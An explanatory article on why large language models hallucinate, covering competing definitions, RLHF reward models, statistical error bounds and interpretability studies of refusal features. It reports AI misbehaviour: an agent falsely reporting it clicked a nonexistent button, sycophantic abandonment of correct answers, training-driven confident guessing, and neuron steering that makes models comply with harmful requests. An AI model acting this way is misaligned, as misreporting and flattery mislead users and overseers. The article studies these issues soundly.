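# Hallucination in large language models: confident false answers and the explanation that models are trained to satisfy users rather than be accurate

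## What counts as a hallucination, and what the satisfaction explanation claims

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of writing to produce text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. Much of what they produce is right, but they sometimes give a false answer in the same confident tone as a true one, which researchers call a hallucination. People disagree about why this happens. One popular explanation is that developers tune models to win approval from the people who use or rate them, and those people may approve of a confident answer whether or not it is correct.

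In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Kalai is the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", and the year was 2001. None of the models searched the web.

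ChatGPT gave the right university, and all three titles would suit a machine learning researcher. A reader who didn't know the true title would find nothing odd in any of them. Wrong answers can also vary within a single product. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, describes one chatbot that produced three different titles for the same dissertation, all wrong.

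A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported. The "presents as fact" condition excludes fiction and other invention on request, which Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, treat as creativity, though they admit a grey zone. Researchers disagree about whether the statement's falsity or its lack of support is what matters.

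### Competing definitions

Kalai and his co-authors define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so the only test is whether the statement is true. They also mention a common alternative, which defines a hallucination as text with no grounding in the training data or in the prompt, including any documents the user supplied. The two definitions usually pick out the same answers. The three titles, for example, were false, and no accurate record of Kalai's career could have supported them. The definitions differ when the training data is itself wrong. If a model repeats a conspiracy theory from thousands of web pages, its answer is false but well grounded, so it is a hallucination only under the first definition. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, defines hallucination as a departure from the user's input or the training data and treats factual accuracy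 as a separate matter.

An older distinction, between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, comes from research on automatic summaries, where readers can compare the output with the source document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) defined a hallucination as any part of a summary that the document did not support. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by machine and one by BBC journalists. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most of these were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong.

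The few remaining extrinsic hallucinations were true. For example, one article in the paper is about the London mayoral race but doesn't give the year. A machine summary and the human journalist both correctly added "2016", so both hallucinated under this definition. Maynez and colleagues accepted such additions when they were accurate.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, gave more precise definitions, in which intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output is something the source can neither support nor contradict. The meaning of "extrinsic" has since shifted. Kalai and colleagues use it for statements that contradict the training data or external reality, whereas in the older sense an extrinsic hallucination may be true. A percentage of "extrinsic hallucinations" therefore means little unless we know which definition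 the researchers used. What counts as a hallucination also depends on the task. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that additions that don't belong in a summary can be welcome in open-ended conversation, as long as they are not false.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to combine all of this in one definition. A tester must first choose a reference world W, such as a source document, a database, a web page or the real world. The tester must also state how much of W the model can access and choose a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. The output y, given in response to an input x, is then split into its separate claims C(y). A truth function T, which depends on W and P, labels each claim true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if T(x,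 c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

Their example is a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street in London. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if W is the passage but correct if W is the real world. Claims labeled "unknown" do not count as hallucinations, which excludes much of the older extrinsic category.

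Liu and colleagues also want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors caused by a wrong internal picture of the world. They separate these from "incentive or reward errors", in which the model may register its own uncertainty but training has pushed it to sound confident anyway. The satisfaction explanation describes nearly the same thing. Under a strict reading of the restriction, that explanation would be wrong by definition, because any answer it accounted for would not count as a hallucination. But the formal test applies only to the text, so a false title fails it whatever the cause. It seems better to follow the formal test and use evidence to settle the cause.

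### Where the lines blur

Ji and colleagues give an example of a summary that says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021, when the source article says 2019. Every definition counts this as a hallucination. In their harder example, the summary adds that China has already started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention. A researcher who studies summaries would label the addition extrinsic without checking whether it is true, but someone who counts only falsehoods would have to check.

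Suppose a model's training text ends in early 2022, and its answer today to "Who reigns in Britain?" is Elizabeth II. The answer is false but sounds as confident as any other. Because the training data supported it, it is not a hallucination under a grounding definition. It is better called an outdated fact, which newer information would correct.

Reasoning errors are harder to classify. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3. They class this as an intrinsic hallucination, because the answer contradicts the prompt. But no information was missing. The model handles text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward, and DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, reliably gets it right. Alansari and Luqman go further and include an answer of 50 to 5+5x5 among their sample hallucinations (the correct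 answer is 30). Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, make logical contradiction part of the definition. This looks too broad, because a wrong sum misuses information the model had, while an invented dissertation title fills a gap where information was lacking. Still, both errors produce a confident false statement, and a user who sees only the answer may be unable to tell which kind it is.

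Models that carry out tasks on a computer, usually called agents, can hallucinate in their actions. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent is told to click "Submit" on a payment form. The page offers only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", but the agent reports clicking "Submit". Liu and colleagues count this as a hallucination because the action presupposes a button that does not exist. If the agent had listed the buttons correctly and then picked the wrong one, they would call it a planning error.

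### Sycophancy, lies and "bullshit"

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, cite work by Sharma and colleagues that documented it in five deployed assistants. Sycophancy overlaps with hallucination but is not the same thing. A chatbot that endorses a user's wrong date is both sycophantic and hallucinating, but one that praises a dull poem may have flattered someone without stating anything checkable. In the dissertation case, the question contained no opinion to agree with and no hint of a preferred title. So if that answer was an attempt to win approval, the approval must be for something other than agreement, perhaps for giving a complete and definite answer at all.

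A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that someone else will believe it. Calling the ChatGPT answer a lie would require showing that something in the model marked the title as wrong and that the model aimed to deceive. Whether the model marked the title as wrong can at least be investigated. The claim that it aimed to deceive is much larger, and the wrong title alone does not support it.

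The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech that is indifferent to truth. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about a 2024 paper of that name by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, quotes his contrast with lying. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and may say something true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that "bullshit" fits language models better than "hallucination" does, because a model does not misperceive anything. They have a point about the metaphor, but if indifference to truth is a feature of how the model works, it is as much behind the correct answers as the false ones and so can't be used to tell them apart. Müller and colleagues reply that users meet confident falsehoods whatever they are called, and have to decide what to do about them.

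### How developers make a chatbot

Developers first train a base model only to predict text. The model receives a stretch of writing and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. Training compares those probabilities with the piece that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that piece slightly more likely. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text. The training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI notes, and gives the model only examples of fluent language.

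A base model makes a poor assistant. It may continue a question with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, on sample conversations, on tasks with checkable results (such as sums or code with tests), and on human preferences. The satisfaction explanation concerns the training on human preferences.

The standard method here is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they like better. They cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, so developers use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the common version these numbers have a precise meaning. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted chance that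 a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

Developers then train the chatbot's model further. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. No step in this loop checks whether an answer is true. Developers can ask raters to check facts, and some raters will, but truth affects the result only to the extent that raters noticed and preferred it and the reward model learned that preference.

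### Calibration and abstention

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance. Similarly, a language model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model with little knowledge can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low where it should be. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's answers convey its confidence. Müller and colleagues stress that calibration is a property of the model's internal probabilities, and users don't learn these unless the wording of the answer reflects them.

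The simplest way for a model to avoid hallucinating is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying "I don't know". A model that always abstained would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. It is hard to abstain at the right moments, and more knowledge can make this harder. In OpenAI's illustration, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

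### The satisfaction explanation as four claims

The idea that models satisfy users instead of being accurate combines several claims, each of which requires its own evidence.

1. **People sometimes prefer the false answer.** Offered an invented title and an honest "I don't know", some raters choose the title. Experimenters can test this with pairs of answers whose truth they have already established.

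2. **The reward model learns this preference.** It gives the false answer the higher score. This does not follow automatically from the first claim, because if only one rater in ten falls for an error, an accurate reward model will still favour the truth. The errors have to win often on some type of question, or share a feature such as a confident tone that wins in general.

3. **Optimising against the reward model produces more false answers.** The test is to put the same questions to the same model before and after RLHF. The result is not obvious in advance: Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions included.

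4. **The model had some internal sign that the answer was doubtful.** Its probabilities, or other measurable activity inside it, differed from those behind a sound answer, and the confident false answer came out anyway.

People who repeat the explanation tend to leave out the fourth claim, but the word "rather" in "satisfy users rather than be accurate" depends on it. A model can sacrifice accuracy for approval only if it could have answered more accurately. If nothing inside GPT-4o distinguished the invented title from a real one, training did not suppress a better answer, because the model had none to give, not even a well-founded "I don't know". Training on approval might still have made it sound confident, which is a separate fault.

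The fourth claim has some support. Müller and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. An open question about a title is harder because the model isn't given possible answers to choose from. Even then, a chatbot that produces three different titles for one dissertation shows a kind of uncertainty, since its probability was evidently spread over several titles. This doesn't establish whether the model could have used that spread to decide to abstain.

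One of the two main rivals to the satisfaction explanation is the statistical explanation, which is that fitting a model to text produces false statements wherever the facts follow no learnable pattern, as with strangers' birthdays. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* contains an early version of this explanation. If it is right, base models should hallucinate before anyone has rated their answers.

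In 2025, Kalai and colleagues added the test-scoring explanation, which is that models guess because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. As in the satisfaction explanation, training rewards confident guesses, but the reward comes from test scores and doesn't depend on a user or rater liking the answer.

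## Why a model trained only on text invents a stranger's birthday

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer in day-month form and only if it knew the date. They asked three times and got 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, so all three dates were wrong.

DeepSeek-V3 had already gone through post-training, so the trial can't show which stage of training caused it to invent dates. Raters may have taught the model to give any date rather than refuse. To separate the stages, Kalai and colleagues consider a base model, before post-training. They prove that even if every sentence in the training text were true, a base model that fits the text well would still state falsehoods about some kinds of fact.

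Some language models never state a falsehood, such as one that always abstains or one that only recites true training text word for word. But both are bad at predicting new text, which is the aim of pretraining (the training that produces a base model). A model that perfectly copied the source of the text would make no errors either, but learning to do so would take an impossibly large amount of text. The proof therefore concerns models that predict well after seeing a large but limited amount.

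### From writing statements to recognising them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with an easier task, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. In this task, a classifier labels a finished statement as valid or an error. Half of the test statements are true and come from the same source as the training text, while the rest are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. In their illustration, "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is valid and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is an error.

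Nobody trains a base model to do this, but it can do it anyway, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. We pick a threshold and label a statement valid if its probability is above it. The proof sets the threshold at 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. The following then holds for any base model:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
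- **err_iiv** is the share of Is-It-Valid test statements that the model, used as a classifier, labels wrongly.
- **V** is the set of valid statements and **E** the set of plausible falsehoods. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each, so the threshold is 1/|E|.
- **δ** compares the model with the source of the text. Take all the statements above the threshold, add up the probability the model gives them, and do the same for the source. δ is the difference between the two totals, ignoring its sign.

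The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classifier can go wrong. One is accepting a falsehood. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates each accepted one with probability above 1/|E|, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

The classifier can also reject a true statement. Suppose the rejected true statements make up 20% of the source text. They are then 10% of the test, since only half the test is true. To match the source, the model must also give statements below the threshold a total probability of 20%, give or take δ. True statements can account for very little of that, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to false statements, so the model will sometimes generate them.

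A model that can't tell valid statements from errors will write errors, so whatever makes them hard to tell apart also causes false output. Spelling follows patterns, so base models rarely misspell. Sometimes the difficulty comes from the model's own limits. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two words before it. It can use only "out of" to continue both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", so it can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind" and is wrong at least half the time. A better model fixes this, but it still can't work out a stranger's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern.

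### Why pretraining keeps δ small

δ is a measure of miscalibration. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 80% of what a model generates but only 60% of the source text. The model is then overconfident about them as a group, and δ is 0.2. Anyone with samples of the training text and of the model's output can estimate it.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. It minimises the loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text x. If the model assigns too much total probability to the high-probability group, scaling down the whole group's probabilities and moving the difference to all other text will lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the loss with respect to this scaling. The steepness is zero at a minimum, so a model that is flexible enough to make the adjustment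 and has trained long enough should end up with a small δ.

This is a weak requirement, since even a useless model that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero. There is also some direct evidence of calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala point out that their theory concerns calibration in free text, which is different and much harder to measure.

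### Facts that appear once

For birthdays, err_iiv depends on how many the model never saw in training. We can't count what is missing from a sample, but we can estimate it with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next item is new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the next bird has about a one in five chance of being a new species.

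In 2024, Kalai and Vempala applied this to language models. Their result covers "arbitrary" facts, which no rule determines. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn how numbers work. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the release year of *The Shining* as an example of an arbitrary fact, which a model can learn only through repetition. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes whole sentences of this kind will mostly write false ones. If half of such sentences appear only once in the training text, Kalai and Vempala expect a calibrated model to make up about half of those it writes.

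Kalai and colleagues extend the result to questions and to "I don't know" answers. For N training examples, and with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday, and "min" picks the question with the fewest. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of them. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than about sr, so calibration alone doesn't require a much higher rate.

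If the training text never mentions a person, it contains no information about their birthday. The main step in the proof is therefore to treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training ends. No training method can beat chance at guessing a date that hasn't been drawn yet.

### A worked example with 1,000 people

In an example with 1,000 people, each person has one true birthday and 364 wrong dates, so there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The training text contains 1,600 true birthday statements, each about a person picked at random. On average, about 200 people never come up, about 320 come up exactly once and the other 480 come up more often. The singleton rate, which is the share of training statements about people who come up only once, is 320/1,600, or 20%. This matches the 20% of people who never come up.

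A good base model learns the 800 birthdays in its training text. Nothing in that text favors any date for the other 200 people, so the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 days. If it then produces one birthday for each of the 1,000 people, it will get the 800 right and give an average of about 0.5 correct answers among the other 200, so just under 20% of its answers will be wrong.

The general bound gives nearly the same figure. Each birthday the model has learned has a probability of 1/1,000, far above the threshold of 1/364,000. Each possible date for a missing person has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold. The classifier therefore rejects every statement about the missing people, including the 200 true ones, so err_iiv is 10%. Since |V|/|E| is about 0.3% and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least 19.7%.

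The 20% figure is a share of the birthday statements in the training text, not of the people. Of the 800 people mentioned, 40% are mentioned only once. The model in this example knows their birthdays perfectly, and they matter only because their number indicates how many other people are missing from the text. A real model may also fail to learn a fact it saw once, in which case its error rate will be higher.

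The example uses direct counting. The general formula guarantees nothing for only 1,600 statements, because its correction term is far above 100% at that size. The correction falls to about 1.5 percentage points with 100 million statements.

### Why the model doesn't just say "I don't know"

If we change the model to answer "I don't know" for the 200 missing people, although the training text never does, it makes no errors. The theorem still holds, because δ has risen to 0.2. If the model instead answers "1 January" for all of them, δ is again about 0.2, but the model is still wrong almost 200 times. So a model has to be miscalibrated to get below the error bound, but miscalibration doesn't by itself make it more truthful.

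Pretraining discourages a model from saying "I don't know" because people rarely write that. Kalai and Vempala note that writers seldom begin a claim and then break off to admit they have no idea. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not solve this. If 30% of the birthday questions in that text are answered with "I don't know", the model that Kalai and colleagues construct gives the same answer for 30% of the people who don't appear in the text and invents a date for the other 70%. It has learned how often people say they don't know, but what people don't know has little to do with which facts are missing from the model's training text.

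Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the paper, that a finished chatbot that has learned not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

### How far the result reaches

Real facts are less evenly distributed than birthdays in an invented population. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, separates two conclusions that readers of Kalai and Vempala often conflate: that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all, and that it does so at roughly the rate of missing facts. Under weaker assumptions, the bound no longer constrains the hallucination rate once the training text is large enough. To keep the bound for very large collections, Kalai and Vempala have to assume that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely. This is nearly true of birthdays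 but less true of lunches, since some people eat the same thing every day and a model can learn that.

Miao and Kearns (2025) studied the relation experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They considered treating the bound as an exact equation, but the coefficients varied too much with the model's type, its size and the data, so they kept to the general relationship between one-off facts, miscalibration and hallucination. The 20% in the birthday example is therefore best read as an illustration, not a forecast for any particular model.

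The result also does not cover everything that models invent. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to make up references to articles and books. Even an uncited paper usually appears on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as a model too small to store every title along with the rest of what it must learn. The title of Kalai's dissertation is probably not a singleton either, so the three invented titles support the statistical explanation less strongly than the three invented birthdays do.

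The bound also applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers questions from a database or with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. Looking up a birthday also avoids the problem, since the model doesn't have to recall the date. Vempala, presenting Kalai and colleagues' work in December 2025, said there was no reason in principle why post-training couldn't eliminate the errors.

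Some experimental evidence supports this. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training models to hold back when they are unsure. A small model, with about 4 billion parameters, learned to match its stated confidence to its accuracy about as well as much larger leading models do. The evidence is only partial because the main test used hard mathematics problems, where a model can check its own work in a way it can't with a stranger's birthday.

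### The claim that no model can avoid it

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model a computer can run must hallucinate, whatever its design or training data. They represent the truth as a function that gives exactly one correct output for every input, and they count any other output from a model as a hallucination.

Their proof adapts Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which he used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with any list of models that a program could generate, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and a list of all possible questions, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to s₀ as something other than what h₀ outputs, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than what h₁ outputs, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question must also differ from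 the outputs of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. A single model counts as a list of one, so the result covers any computable model.

The mathematics is sound, but it supports a much weaker claim than the paper's title. The "truth" in the proof is a function f chosen to contradict the models. Any given model fails on some f, but that f need not describe birthdays, chemistry or anything else people ask about. Xu and colleagues apply this result to real questions by saying that their formal world is part of the real one, which is the weakest step in the argument. They also name concrete tasks that are too hard for models with limited computing time, such as listing every possible string of a given length, but a model that can't finish such a list can still say so.

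Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. They also accept that their theorem does not apply to models that draw on outside knowledge, such as a database. The theorem therefore covers only models that work unaided and must eventually answer questions beyond their training data.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, repeat the strong claim and add problems that no algorithm can solve in every case. The best known is the halting problem, deciding whether a given program will ever stop. They prove that any model will be wrong about infinitely many programs, but the model in their proof can output only 0 or 1, so it cannot abstain. They fairly describe refusal as a sign of incompleteness, but a model that refuses to answer is not hallucinating.

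Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal result but deny that it matters in practice. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. For example, infinitely many questions are more than a billion characters long, and nobody asks them. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, developers can make the probability of hallucination as small as they like, even though the model will still fail on infinitely many inputs. If a model hallucinates often, the cause must then be its data or its algorithm.

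This is a good reply to Xu and colleagues, but it doesn't answer the argument about birthdays. Suzuki and colleagues treat Kalai and Vempala's result as outside their scope because they assume that the training data is good enough, but for a stranger's birthday the necessary data is missing.

### What is left for approval to explain

A base model invents birthdays because it fits its training text well and that text leaves some birthdays out. This happens before any training on approval from raters, reward models or users, so training to satisfy users can't fully explain confident false answers.

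Training models to satisfy users could still explain why invented birthdays persist after pretraining. Pretraining explains why DeepSeek-V3 had no correct date to give and why the date changed each time, but not why a finished chatbot gave a date when the user had asked for one only if it knew. Post-training could have taught the model to decline, but either raters who like definite answers or tests that give no credit for abstaining could have prevented that.

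In the worked example, the model puts nearly all the probability on one date for a person it has learned about and spreads it over 365 dates for a stranger. The date it prints looks the same either way, but in this simple case the base model's internal probabilities already reflect the difference between knowing and guessing, before any post-training.

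## What happens inside a model that half knows a name

Real chatbots are more complicated than the model in the birthday example. The fourth claim of the satisfaction explanation requires an internal sign of doubt, and researchers have looked for one by asking models to assess themselves and by measuring their internal activity.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether base models with up to 52 billion parameters could assess their own answers. The researchers had a model answer a question, showed it that answer with the options "true" and "false", and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Without examples of the task in the prompt, this probability was usually near 50%. With examples, the answers that the largest model rated as probably true were correct far more often than its answers overall.

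They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. If we pair a new question that the largest model usually gets right with one it usually gets wrong, its prediction is higher for the first in about 86% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When the model was trained only on trivia, this figure fell to 61% on a story-completion test.

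So base models contain information about their own reliability, but they don't necessarily use it when they answer, since the predictions required extra training. Base models also seem to avoid non-answers even before training on human ratings. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", even the largest model chose it too rarely.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

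To find out whether a finished chatbot uses such information, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. Neurons, the simple units that make up most of a language model, are hard to interpret because each one usually does several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore built a substitute network out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they mapped which features raised or lowered the activity of others, then tested the map by turning features up or down in the original model.

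One of the names Lindsey and colleagues tested was Michael Batkin, a person the model has no information about. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the question in a chat and requested a one-word answer, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of him. They attribute the difference to post-training, which discourages such guesses when the model acts as an assistant.

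In the chat version, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but on this question a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards an apology. Features that respond to the chat format activate the "can't answer" group, so refusal appears to be the default for any question in a chat. Features for unfamiliar names increase the group's activation further.

If the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activate a group of "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

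Lindsey and colleagues could make the model give a false answer by interfering with this pathway. When they turned up the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess, although it had no new information about him. When they turned the same features down during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

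The model makes a similar error without any interference when it half knows a name. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and co-author of the study, it declined to name one. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan case were also active on the Karpathy question, but more weakly. When the researchers turned them down far enough, the model declined to answer that question too.

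The pathway seems to respond more to whether a name is familiar than to whether the model has the requested fact. A familiar name suppresses the refusal, and the model then produces the most plausible title it can. This would also help explain why models guess more about niche items than about invented ones. GPT-4o's answer about Adam Kalai's dissertation may have a similar cause, since Kalai has published widely and his name is probably familiar to the model. Only a similar trace of GPT-4o could confirm that.

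The Karpathy case fits poorly with the satisfaction explanation, because the model's internal sign of whether it knew the answer was mostly wrong, so the model wasn't overriding a clear sign that the answer was unknown. The activity was weaker than for a question about Michael Jordan's sport, which might count as doubt, but correct answers about moderately famous researchers may show equally weak activity. Post-training also made this model more likely to refuse, even when the user had asked for a single word.

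Training on approval could still have affected how familiar a name must be before the model answers instead of refusing. If raters disliked needless refusals, for example, training might have lowered that threshold and made the model guess more often. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this.

The researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published cases from these successes. To their surprise, turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They also had to push features well beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

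### The same kind of signal in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. In the smaller Gemma 2, one feature responds to "12 Angry Men" and another, the "unknown" feature, responds to the non-existent "20 Angry Men". Misspellings such as "Michael Joordan" also activate the "unknown" feature.

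The researchers found these features in the base model, then adjusted them in the chat version while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. When they turned up the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma model, it refused almost every question. When they altered the model so that it could not produce this feature, refusals fell sharply. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The larger Gemma model and Llama showed the same pattern more weakly.

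Models therefore learn to recognise names from training on text, and post-training appears to connect this recognition to refusal. The connection is imperfect. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller model whether it was sure it knew a given person or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

Their most direct evidence for the fourth claim comes from a different feature, in the chat version of an older Gemma model. They excluded every question that the model refused to answer and compared its right answers with its wrong ones. Just before an answer began, this feature tended to be more active if the answer would be wrong. In ordinary text, the feature responds to statements that something is undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". So the model gave false answers even when a sign of uncertainty was present.

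The feature is a weak sign of whether an answer is right. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, it distinguishes them about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This correlation also doesn't establish that the feature influences the answer or that the model could have used it to abstain.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) is more sceptical about such signals and argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. The Karpathy error fits this view. The model drew on real associations between a researcher, his field and a famous paper, so its internal activity may have looked much like successful recall.

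### A few neurons linked to compliance

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the satisfaction explanation. The Tsinghua University team looked for individual neurons that predict hallucination in six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. For each model, they sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions the model always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong.

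For each neuron j, they then measured its contribution to the output of its layer (one stage of the network) while the model produced the words of the answer:

contribution of j = ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖.

Here h_j is neuron j's part of the layer's output, h is the whole output, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The researchers fitted a classifier to these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The classifier kept between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model. The "H-Neurons" are those whose contributions predicted a wrong answer.

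In a trivia test where half the answers were wrong, these small sets classified 70% to 84% of answers correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for random sets of neurons of the same size. Accuracy varied more on questions about invented things, such as a non-existent medicine. It was 97% in Llama-3.3-70B but 43% in Llama-3.1-8B, where random neurons did better. This last result contradicts the paper's claim that H-Neurons beat random ones in every model and test.

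Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and ran four tests:

- **False premises:** whether the model answers a question about something like cats' feathers without correcting it.
- **Misleading context:** whether it follows a false passage in the prompt, such as one about Marie Curie.
- **Sycophancy:** whether it gives up a correct answer when the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
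- **Harmful requests:** whether it helps with something its safety training should make it refuse.

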